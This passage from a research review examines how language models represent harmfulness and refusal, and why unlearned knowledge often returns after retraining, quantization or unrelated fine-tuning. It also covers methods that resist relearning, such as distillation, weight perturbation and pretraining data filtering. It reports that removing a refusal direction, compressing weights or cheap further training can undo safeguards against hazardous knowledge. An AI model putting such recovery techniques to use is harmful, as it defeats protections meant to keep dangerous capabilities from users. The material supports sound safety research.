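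In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that the pretrained models they tested refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In two model families, fine-tuning seemed to strengthen a refusal mechanism that was already there. Some of the pretrained models' refusals could come from chatbot conversations in their training text. LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, did not fit the pattern. However, Kissane and colleagues later found that Pythia, another model trained on older text, refused 13% of the harmful requests.

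### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model does not always refuse a request it recognizes as harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that one pattern of internal activity, the refusal direction, largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Researchers often assumed that this pattern also represented harmfulness.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They read the models' activity at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token before the reply, which belongs to the formatting that follows the instruction. The difference showed up when a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end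 of the instruction, the activity for harmful requests that the model went on to accept resembled the activity for other harmful requests, but just before the reply it resembled the activity for other accepted requests. The models therefore seemed to detect the harm first and determine the response a few tokens later.

The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction at the earlier position and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the model's activity could make it refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone could not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models to answer "Certainly" or "No" when asked whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request such as how to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding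 the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

A reader of the researchers' summary objected that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making refusal words more likely. That weakens the claim that it represents the concept of refusal, but the harmfulness direction still changed the models' judgment in a way that the refusal direction did not. *HARC* (2026) also found the two separable, and improved safety by training models to link them.

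The internal sign of harm also lasts beyond a reply's opening words, where refusals act. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this sign grows clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, at least when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's activity there. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the sign survived even fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions.

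All of these experiments used models that had already been through safety training. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) looked at activity before and after that training in vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. They gave five models harmful questions about images and asked for the answer either in words or as a location in the image, a task known as grounding. The models refused far less often when marking a location. On questions that invited social stereotypes, for instance, the average refusal rate was 75.9% in words and 16.7% in grounding.

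The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on data that included refusals in the grounding format. Across three kinds of harm, the average refusal rate for grounding requests rose by 76 to 90 percentage points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 2.3 to 3.5 points. The models' internal representations of harmful requests moved closer to those of known harmful prompts, and their representations of harmless requests stayed near those of harmless prompts.

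The shift could reflect the models' new readiness to refuse, rather than a new ability to recognize the harm in these requests. Shayegani and colleagues measured activity at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal but not harmfulness. One model, VisionReasoner-7B, also appears to have recognized much of the harm already. Before the fine-tuning, its written reasoning favored refusal for 64.5% of the stereotype questions, but it still marked a person or object in more than 99% of them.

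### Better recognition and more compliance

Recognizing a harmful request, being ready to refuse it and being able to fulfil it are separate things, and training can change one without the others. A simple model of detection makes this concrete. Suppose that a model gives each request a harm score and refuses any request that scores above a threshold c. Let safe requests average 0 and harmful ones average d, both spread around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then

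AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. By this formula, the scores that Tsatsos measured for Llama-3.1-8B correspond to a d of about 1.9 in the pretrained model and 2.3 in the chat version. The thresholds below are invented.

| | d | c | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.9 | 1.5 | 66% | 7% |
| Better recognition | 2.3 | 1.5 | 79% | 7% |
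| Lower threshold | 1.9 | 0.5 | 92% | 31% |

The model refuses more often in both cases, but only a lower threshold makes it refuse more safe requests. Both changes make the model less likely to give a harmful answer without improving its ability to write one.

Safe requests that sound dangerous can help distinguish a lower threshold for refusing from better recognition of harm. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught pretrained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to refuse, using plain examples, examples with written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful, or pairs of better and worse replies. Plain examples raised Llama's refusals of safe but alarming requests from 6% to 60%, much as a lower threshold would. In Gemma, examples with reasoning barely changed such refusals (from 0.4% to 0.8%) but cut harmful replies on one set of tests from 72% to 8%. That looks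 more like better recognition, or at least better use of it.

The same experiments come close to testing for rebound, because Nguyen and colleagues gave the pretrained and trained models identical prompts, including some designed to get past refusals. All nine trained models gave fewer harmful replies than the pretrained models they came from, on both sets of harmful prompts. For example, the pretrained Gemma gave harmful replies to 59% of one set, while its trained versions gave harmful replies to between 3% and 44%. There was no rebound with these prompts, though other ways of eliciting the behavior could give a different result.

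One result in Shayegani and colleagues does look like rebound. When they removed the refusals in the grounding format from the training mixture and kept those in words, the model refused harmful grounding requests less often than it had before this training. The rate fell from 9.7% to 1.8% for direct harm, from 15.0% to zero for stereotypes and from 4.9% to 3.0% for physical dangers. Refusal training in words may have made the behavior easier to elicit in the grounding format, but the mixture also contained ordinary grounding tasks, which train a model to mark a location whenever someone asks for one. Those tasks could have raised compliance by themselves, and the refusals might have had no effect on it or even reduced it. Comparison with a model trained on the grounding tasks without any refusals would show what effect the refusals had.

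Two models can also refuse equally often and still differ internally. In *DangerLens* (2026), Yang, Yan and colleagues made two copies of each of three Qwen models, trained one copy on 1,000 harmful examples, and then gave both the same safety training. Both copies then refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers translated the models' internal activity into lists of 20 likely words and counted the words that named harmful goals or methods. The copies first trained on harmful examples generally had more of these words, although in the 4-billion-parameter model the average difference was only about 0.1 words per list. They also became harmful faster when both copies later went through the same harmful training. Safety training had therefore not erased the effects of the earlier harmful training, but the comparison does not show that it strengthened them, because both copies received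 it.

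## How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearning, unlike refusal training, is meant to remove knowledge from a model. Yet the knowledge often returns after a little further training, and sometimes after none. If the further training did not teach the knowledge again, its return suggests that unlearning only hid it. Whether unlearning also produces rebound is a separate question.

### How unlearning methods work

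The simplest method, gradient ascent, keeps only the −Loss(forget) term of the unlearning objective described earlier. This amounts to minimizing

Loss = log P(forget text)

Gradient ascent pushes down the score of each word in the forget set in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. The push therefore grows as the word becomes less likely, whereas in refusal training the same factor makes the push fade as the model improves. When p has fallen to 1%, the factor is 0.99, close to its maximum, so training never settles down and starts to damage other knowledge. In experiments reported in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), models trained with plain gradient ascent scored zero both on questions about the forget set and on questions about material they were supposed to keep. Developers usually add the retain-set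 term to prevent this damage.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts DPO by keeping only the bad replies. Its loss, averaged over the forget set, is

Loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (P(x)/P₀(x))^β)

where P(x) is the probability of a forget-set text x, P₀(x) is its probability under the original model and β is a constant. Compared with gradient ascent, the push is multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = P(x)/P₀(x). With β = 1, this factor starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the text is ten times less probable than it was, and reaches 0.02 when it is a hundred times less probable. This protects the rest of the model but, as with DPO, training nearly stops once the text is improbable enough, even if the knowledge is still there.

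A third method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activity on forget-set text. It minimizes

Loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h is the activity at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activity there, u is a random direction, and c scales it. The first term makes forget-set text produce a meaningless pattern, and the second keeps activity on other text unchanged. Later layers then receive noise on forget-set text, but whatever they store may be intact.

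*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists these methods as standard and notes that they tend to damage harmless knowledge closely related to the forget set.

### Testing facts that retraining cannot teach

Retraining a model on the facts it has unlearned may teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by retraining on some of the unlearned facts and testing on the rest. They chose facts that are independent of one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 does not help in working out that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

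The model first unlearned both groups of facts and was then retrained on one, with the other held out as a test. Retraining could make the model more likely to state facts of that kind, but it could not teach the held-out answers. If the model answered the test questions much better than a model that had never learned the facts, the answers must still have been in its weights.

Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on Meta's Llama 3 8B, using the years of historical events, exam questions from various subjects, and questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, and set the strength of each so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. After retraining, the unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original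 model given the same retraining.

On the historical years, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Retraining still brought back much of the model's accuracy on the forgotten facts.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was hidden in a model. They taught a model made-up birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. The unlearned birthdays had to still be in the model, because unlearning had not changed the layers that stored them. Accuracy on these birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if a model hid each fact in a different way, because learning to reveal some facts might then not help it reveal the others.

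These results are strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden, but they show no rebound. The original model got the same retraining, and the unlearned models recovered to roughly its accuracy. The margin of error was as large as 5.5 percentage points, so a small rebound could have gone unnoticed.

### Recovery from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether unlearned knowledge returns after training on small amounts of loosely related text. In one experiment, they taught a small model, Phi-1.5, about invented authors and then used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of them. Further training that mentioned only one book by each author led the model to name other books by the same authors.

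For comparison, Hu and colleagues gave the same further training to a copy of Phi-1.5 that had never learned about the authors, and it named none of the missing books. The unlearned model succeeded in 20% to 40% of cases, depending on how long the training lasted. This difference is a clear example of savings. Recovery was weaker after heavier unlearning. Too much further training also reduced it, as the model began to repeat what it had just read.

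Hu and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B. GPT-4 graded the model's written answers from 1 to 10 on how well they addressed the questions. The original model scored 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered the score to between 1.0 and 1.67, and further training on general text that did not contain the answers raised it to between 5.08 and 5.20. The original model did not get this further training, so the comparison cannot test for rebound.

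How much knowledge returns can depend on how researchers test for it. RMU lowered Zephyr's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 51.8% to 30.9%, and further training raised it to 48.1%. The score for its written answers fell from 5.92 to 1.89 and recovered only to 2.24, with the model often repeating the same token. From the multiple-choice results alone, the unlearning would have appeared to fail almost completely.

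Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning lowers the probability of each word in a text without breaking the associations between words. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B to memorize lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly, then made it unlearn the lists. They then retrained the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony", so "Mark" never followed it.

| Times the pair appeared in the original lists | Pair returned after light retraining | After heavier retraining |
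|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% | 100% |
| 5 | 2% | 97% |
| 3 | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The model recovered the pair more often when it had seen the two names together more often. This result supports the idea that training on one part of a memory can bring back another part, at least for simple pairs of words. It does not show that unlearning strengthened the association, since the original model had memorized the lists perfectly.

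### Why sentence structure matters

Hu and colleagues' results seemed to suggest that training on related topics brings knowledge back. A later benchmark, BLUR, supported this. It sorted texts into high, medium and low relevance, and models recovered the most knowledge after training on the most relevant texts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found problems with that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so some models trained for more steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss its peak.

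When Yoon and colleagues trained on each dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the best result for each, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

The researchers then separated the effect of topic from that of sentence structure. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and tested whether it could give those ten authors' full names after retraining. One set of retraining questions asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

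The researchers measured how similar two sentences were by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

Similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

The questions about different authors scored an average of 0.45 against the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors. Training on the questions about different authors also restored far more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, a few updates on these questions brought names back, while questions about the same authors restored none.

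The explanation lies in how training on one text affects the loss on another. A gradient is the direction in which changing a model's weights raises its loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If a step of size η uses the gradient from the retraining text, the loss on the forgotten text changes by approximately

−η × (g_forgotten · g_retraining)

where the two g's are the gradients for the two texts. When they point in similar directions, their product is positive and the loss on the forgotten text falls, even though the model never sees that text. Yoon and colleagues found that similar sentences produced more closely aligned gradients than questions on the same topic did, as well as more similar internal activity.

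Unlearning also affected the wording of an answer more than the name in it. Many answers about the invented authors began with nearly the same phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", and the loss rose faster on this wording than on the names. The names were therefore suppressed less than the model's failure to produce them suggested.

In an invented example, a model originally produces the standard wording 90% of the time and, when it does, follows it with the right name 90% of the time, so it gives the full answer in 81% of cases. Unlearning cuts these two rates to 0.1% and 50%, so the full answer appears only 0.05% of the time. If retraining on other authors restores the wording to 90%, the full answer returns in 45% of cases (0.9 × 0.5), even if the chance of the right name stays at 50%.

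To test this explanation, Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning. The model then suppressed names and wording more evenly, and after 50 unlearning steps the names did not come back. They also found that training a model to refuse these questions was far easier to undo than unlearning.

The main comparison is between two kinds of retraining applied to the same unlearned model. It shows what brings hidden knowledge back, but not whether the original model would have given more or fewer of the names after the same retraining.

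### Recovery without relevant training

A developer can sometimes bring unlearned knowledge back just by compressing a model. Companies often quantize models, which means storing the weights with less precision to save memory. Zhang and colleagues found that models unlearned with some protection for the retain set kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to 4 bits per weight, the average rose to 83%.

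Their experiments included every comparison needed to distinguish retained knowledge from rebound. The table below gives scores on questions about BBC news articles, where 100 means every answer matched the reference. The unlearned model was trained using NPO with a term that kept its predictions on other articles close to the original model's. The clean model was never trained on the articles in the forget set.

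| Model | Before compression | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Unlearned | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| Clean comparison | 33.1 | 36.0 |

Before compression, the unlearned model scored almost the same as the clean one. Afterward it scored 17.7 points above the clean model and 0.7 points below the original, so the unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. The other methods that protected the retain set gave the same result, in these tests and in a second set on the Harry Potter books. Models unlearned with plain gradient ascent or plain NPO recalled less than the clean model when both were compressed, but even before compression they had scored zero on material they were supposed to keep. There was no rebound, since no compressed unlearned model recalled more than the compressed original.

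The likely reason is that unlearning changes most weights only slightly. Quantization rounds each weight to a multiple of

Δ = (largest weight) / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and the largest weight is measured without its sign. If the largest weight is 200, Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. An unlearning step that moves a weight from 3 to 8 disappears at 4 bits, because both values round to zero, but survives at 8 bits. In the experiments, 8-bit compression did indeed have little effect.

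This explanation also suggests why compression would not normally produce rebound. Rounding away the changes made by unlearning makes the model resemble the compressed original, so there is no obvious reason for it to perform better than that model on the unlearned material. A later replication, which used a newer Llama model and facts about invented authors, found similar recovery after both 4-bit compression and compression that deletes small weights.

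Training on unrelated material can also restore unlearned knowledge, which raises the possibility that unlearning works by teaching a model to refuse. In 2026 an independent researcher tested this on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made with a different unlearning method. The researcher could cleanly isolate a refusal direction in only one of them. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but did not improve accuracy on questions about the unlearned material. The results ruled out, with 95% confidence, any gain larger than 1.4 percentage points.

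The model nevertheless retained at least some of the knowledge. Training the same version on unrelated material raised its accuracy from 34.0% to 57.8%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell, so general improvement cannot explain the gain. Unlearning had apparently hidden the knowledge by some means other than refusal, although this result comes from only one model.

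The researcher also looked at explanations for answers that became correct after other changes to the models' internal activity. Only 40% to 47% of the explanations supported the answer the model had chosen. Some of this mismatch came from the unlearned models themselves, which often gave poor explanations even for questions they had answered correctly all along. Multiple-choice accuracy overstated the recovery, as it did in the RMU results from Hu and colleagues.

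### Facts from pretraining and fine-tuning

Many unlearning experiments teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them. This makes it easy to build a comparison model that never learned the facts, but recently learned facts may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. When Deeb and Roger repeated their test on made-up birthdays, recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Recovery is a fraction of the original model's accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy after those two methods must also have been below 35%, close to the 31.2% that a model with no knowledge of the birthdays scored.

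The birthday results are also sensitive to the dataset. An earlier version accidentally gave some people more than one birthday, and retraining on it recovered the forgotten information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, and most of the recovery disappeared for the two methods.

In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of knowledge using DUET, a benchmark of 28,600 questions about real facts (called DUAL in an earlier version of the paper, *The Dual Nature of Unlearning*). They selected facts that Llama-3.1-8B already knew, then made a second version of the model by fine-tuning it on the same facts. They applied unlearning to both versions on facts about cities, and divided the facts into popular and rare by how many Wikipedia pages covered the places and things involved.

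The table shows the results for gradient ascent. Overlap measures how closely an answer's wording matches the reference. Another language model judged whether the answer was correct.

| Model and facts | Overlap before | Overlap after | Judged accuracy before | Judged accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, rare | 69% | 48% | 58% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 99% | 35% | 77% | 51% |
| Pretrained, popular | 77% | 92% | 92% | 80% |
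| Fine-tuned, popular | 94% | 21% | 86% | 26% |

For popular facts in the pretrained model, overlap with the reference wording rose from 77% to 92% after unlearning, but judged accuracy fell from 92% to 80%. The other two unlearning methods also raised overlap and lowered accuracy. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret the rise in overlap as unlearning that accidentally taught the model the facts it was meant to forget. That would be an extreme rebound, since the same questions would draw out more of the knowledge after unlearning than before. But the rise is weak evidence of rebound, because a model can match the reference wording more closely while getting fewer facts right, for example by answering more briefly.

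The fine-tuned model forgot popular facts much more thoroughly than the pretrained model, but it also lost more of the facts it was supposed to keep. Its judged accuracy on those facts fell from 86% to 56%, while the pretrained model's fell from 84% to 75%. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore have been general damage to the model.

The comparison also does not cleanly separate knowledge learned in pretraining from knowledge learned in fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model had learned the same facts in both stages. It shows that an extra round of training on a fact changes how the model responds to unlearning. Borisiuk and colleagues compared each model with itself before unlearning and did not retrain either one afterward, so their results provide little evidence about savings.

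*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) raises the same concern about models that process both images and text. It compares real faces and landmarks with invented ones that the models learned through fine-tuning, and warns that removal methods that work on the invented ones may not work on real ones. But fine-tuned knowledge is not always easy to remove. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Yoon and colleagues, models learned about invented authors through fine-tuning and still recovered some of what they had unlearned.

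### Whether unlearned models overtake the original

Hu and colleagues also report an average score of 6.2 for a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and then been trained further, higher than the 5.92 they report for the original Zephyr-7B. This isn't clear evidence of rebound, because they tested two models and do not state which one scored 6.2. Even if it was Zephyr, the original might also have improved with the same training.

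As in the earlier worked example, an unlearned model can gain more than the original without overtaking it. A simple model of learning shows what overtaking would take. Suppose that a model gives a fact probability p, and that each training step raises the fact's score, s, in proportion to 1 − p. If p = eˢ/(1 + eˢ), then after a total amount of training K,

s + eˢ = s₀ + e^(s₀) + K

where s₀ is the starting score. With K = 8, a model that starts at 2% reaches 75%, while one that starts at 80% reaches 92%. In this simplified picture the unlearned model can't overtake the original, because it follows the same path from further back.

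Rebound would occur only if unlearning changed how the model responds to later training. If each training step had twice as much effect on the unlearned model, it would still reach only 91%, just short of the original. With three times the effect, it would reach 95% and overtake the original. Unlearning could make each step more effective in a real model, for example by aligning the model's gradients more closely with those of the retraining text.

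If the original model answers every question correctly, an unlearned model can match its accuracy but not exceed it. To find such an effect, researchers would need questions that the original sometimes gets wrong, or would need to measure the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. They would also need to test both models throughout the retraining, since Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can peak early and then decline.

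## The view that a behavior can be removed or kept out

Most of the unlearning methods whose effects wore off quickly start from a fully trained model and alter its outputs or internal activity while changing as little else as possible. The behavior may return quickly because of that approach, rather than because suppressed behaviors always do. The evidence for this comes from methods that change far more of the model, or that intervene before it learns the behavior.

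### Forgotten images that come back

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning by training small image classifiers on 50,000 labeled images and then trying to make them forget 500 of those images. Such small models take little compute to train, so the researchers could also train a new one from scratch on the other 49,500 images and use it as the clean comparison model.

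A classifier that has never seen a photo of an airplane will usually still recognize it, because it looks like other airplanes the classifier has seen. So the researchers concentrated on unusual images, which a classifier tends to get right only if it trained on them. The clean model labeled just under half of the unusual airplanes correctly.

After unlearning, many of the other models also scored about 50% on these images, so the unlearning seemed to have worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained every model a little more on the retain set alone, which contained none of the forgotten images. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. The clean model's accuracy hardly changed, so the other models had not learned the missing labels from the retain set.

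The gap of about 50 points is a clear case of savings. Scores were too close to 100% for the experiment to detect rebound. Recovery was somewhat weaker when the further training used images new to the model, which suggests that retraining on familiar examples helps revive others learned alongside them.

### Distance between weights

Some unlearning methods held up better than others. The ones that failed worst changed the model's outputs or internal activity on the forget set, while methods that also shrank the model's weights were more resistant. Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the weaker methods left the model too close to where it started. They measured this distance as

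d = √(Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ′)²)

where θᵢ and θᵢ′ are the values of a weight before and after unlearning. A larger d generally went with slower recovery. The researchers also moved each model's weights along a straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. With the easily reversed methods, the model often kept working all the way along the line. Between the original and the clean model, however, lay a stretch where accuracy collapsed.

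They then designed methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Another rewards distance directly, in outline by minimizing

Loss = Loss(retain) − λ × d

where λ sets the size of the reward. Both resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. A third method created a barrier on the straight line without moving the weights very far, and it worked less well. The most resistant models were also the least accurate on new images, so the extra protection had a price.

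Distance can't be the whole explanation. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes many weights but not what the model computes, so the forgotten images would come back just as fast. A large distance is more likely a sign that training has broken up whatever stored the memory. Adding noise everywhere does this crudely, which would explain the lost accuracy.

Two newer methods pursue the same goal. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes repeatedly mixing a model's weights with random ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that language models recovered substantially less of what they had unlearned when unlearning also targeted minor components of their representations. In the same tests, the older method of training a model to tolerate small changes to its weights gave inconsistent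 gains.

### Training a new model on the old one's outputs

Random noise damages both wanted and unwanted knowledge. Distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, gives developers more control over which knowledge they rebuild.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model could retain a capability that no longer showed in its outputs. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two models' predictions barely differed. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same predictions, learned Korean about as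 slowly as the English-only model.

The two students gave nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, so the difference came from their starting weights. As in refusal training, the earlier training stopped once the outputs matched, even with Korean still in the weights. A student with random weights starts without Korean and doesn't learn it from a teacher that lacks it.

Developers don't normally have a perfectly clean teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore used models that had been through ordinary unlearning as teachers, and trained students with random initial weights to imitate them. The students relearned the unwanted ability more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data, as we would expect if the ability had been removed.

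The quality of the teacher affects how well the student resists relearning. In one task, models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The best unlearning method left a teacher with 80% accuracy on the operations to keep and 1.3% on those to forget. RMU left a teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, only partly destroys the unlearned model before the distillation:

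θ_student = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting scale. The damaged model then learns to reproduce its earlier outputs. With a higher α, the model relearns the removed behavior more slowly, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

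Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. UNDO slowed relearning on Gemma-2-2B, tested with questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88%, and some existing methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as its original training used. A developer that already distills large models into smaller ones could run unlearning first with little extra work.

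### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

If a model never learns something, later training doesn't have to suppress it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving out documents likely to teach knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, which was 8% to 9% of the documents. Another version used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

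The researchers tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option questions. They therefore dropped the questions other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model never sees the options together.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method similar to RMU. The clean and unlearned image classifiers differed in a similar way.

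A filtered model is close to a clean comparison model, so its resistance mostly reflects how long it takes to learn the material for the first time. Filtering is therefore good evidence that developers can keep knowledge out, but not that they can remove knowledge a model already has.

Teaching a model the material for the first time can also be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for under $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the data may be the real obstacle, since the questions and documents they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn patterns in protein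 sequences. This made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left them about as good at other tasks. Further training restored almost all of the lost performance and cost about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on how fine the filter is. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that, in models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the filtering of whole documents took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, while undoing the filtering of individual tokens took 13 times as many.

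Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented much of this, although no model withstood a combination of attacks.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on documents with false information about the filtered subjects. This had no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions it was meant to make harder. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology vocabulary to guess better, which would mean that the scores rose without the models gaining the dangerous knowledge.

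### Suppression during pretraining

A developer can also use the removed documents to push a model away from a subject while it learns everything else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most strongly medical of the removed documents.

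They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives these counts in millions.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

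This is direct evidence against the claim that suppression makes a behavior easier to elicit. The suppressed models had processed medical documents that were withheld from the filtered models, yet they took longer to learn medicine, so savings were negative. At the largest size, they needed 20 times as much text.

Gradient ascent can badly damage a finished model, but it did limited damage here. At the largest size, the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as an unfiltered model. It did worse than the unfiltered model on biology questions, but only slightly worse than the model with filtering alone. Starting the suppression later in pretraining made medicine even harder to relearn, but damaged other knowledge more.

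The protection is still small in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model's lead over one trained with token-level filtering disappeared by the end of a longer round of medical training. Nobody has yet shown that the trend continues in models as large as the ones companies release.

### Whether a model should know what it must avoid

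Filtering keeps a model from learning about a behavior, but that may make some behaviors harder to control. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. 4chan's share of the training data ranged from zero to 25%.

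Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the patterns for different concepts overlap. They define the overlap of one concept with the others as

E = max |v · vⱼ|

where v is the pattern for that concept, vⱼ stands for each of the other patterns in turn, and every pattern has length 1. In a toy model, the overlap for a rare kind of data fell as the model saw more of it. If toxicity overlaps less with other concepts, steering a model away from it should do less damage to everything else.

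The evidence from Olmo-1B fits this account, though the difference in representation was modest. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% forum text than in the clean model, and they were very accurate in more parts of the network. The effect on behavior was larger. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one of the two sets of prompts.

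| Intervention | Clean data | 10% forum text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

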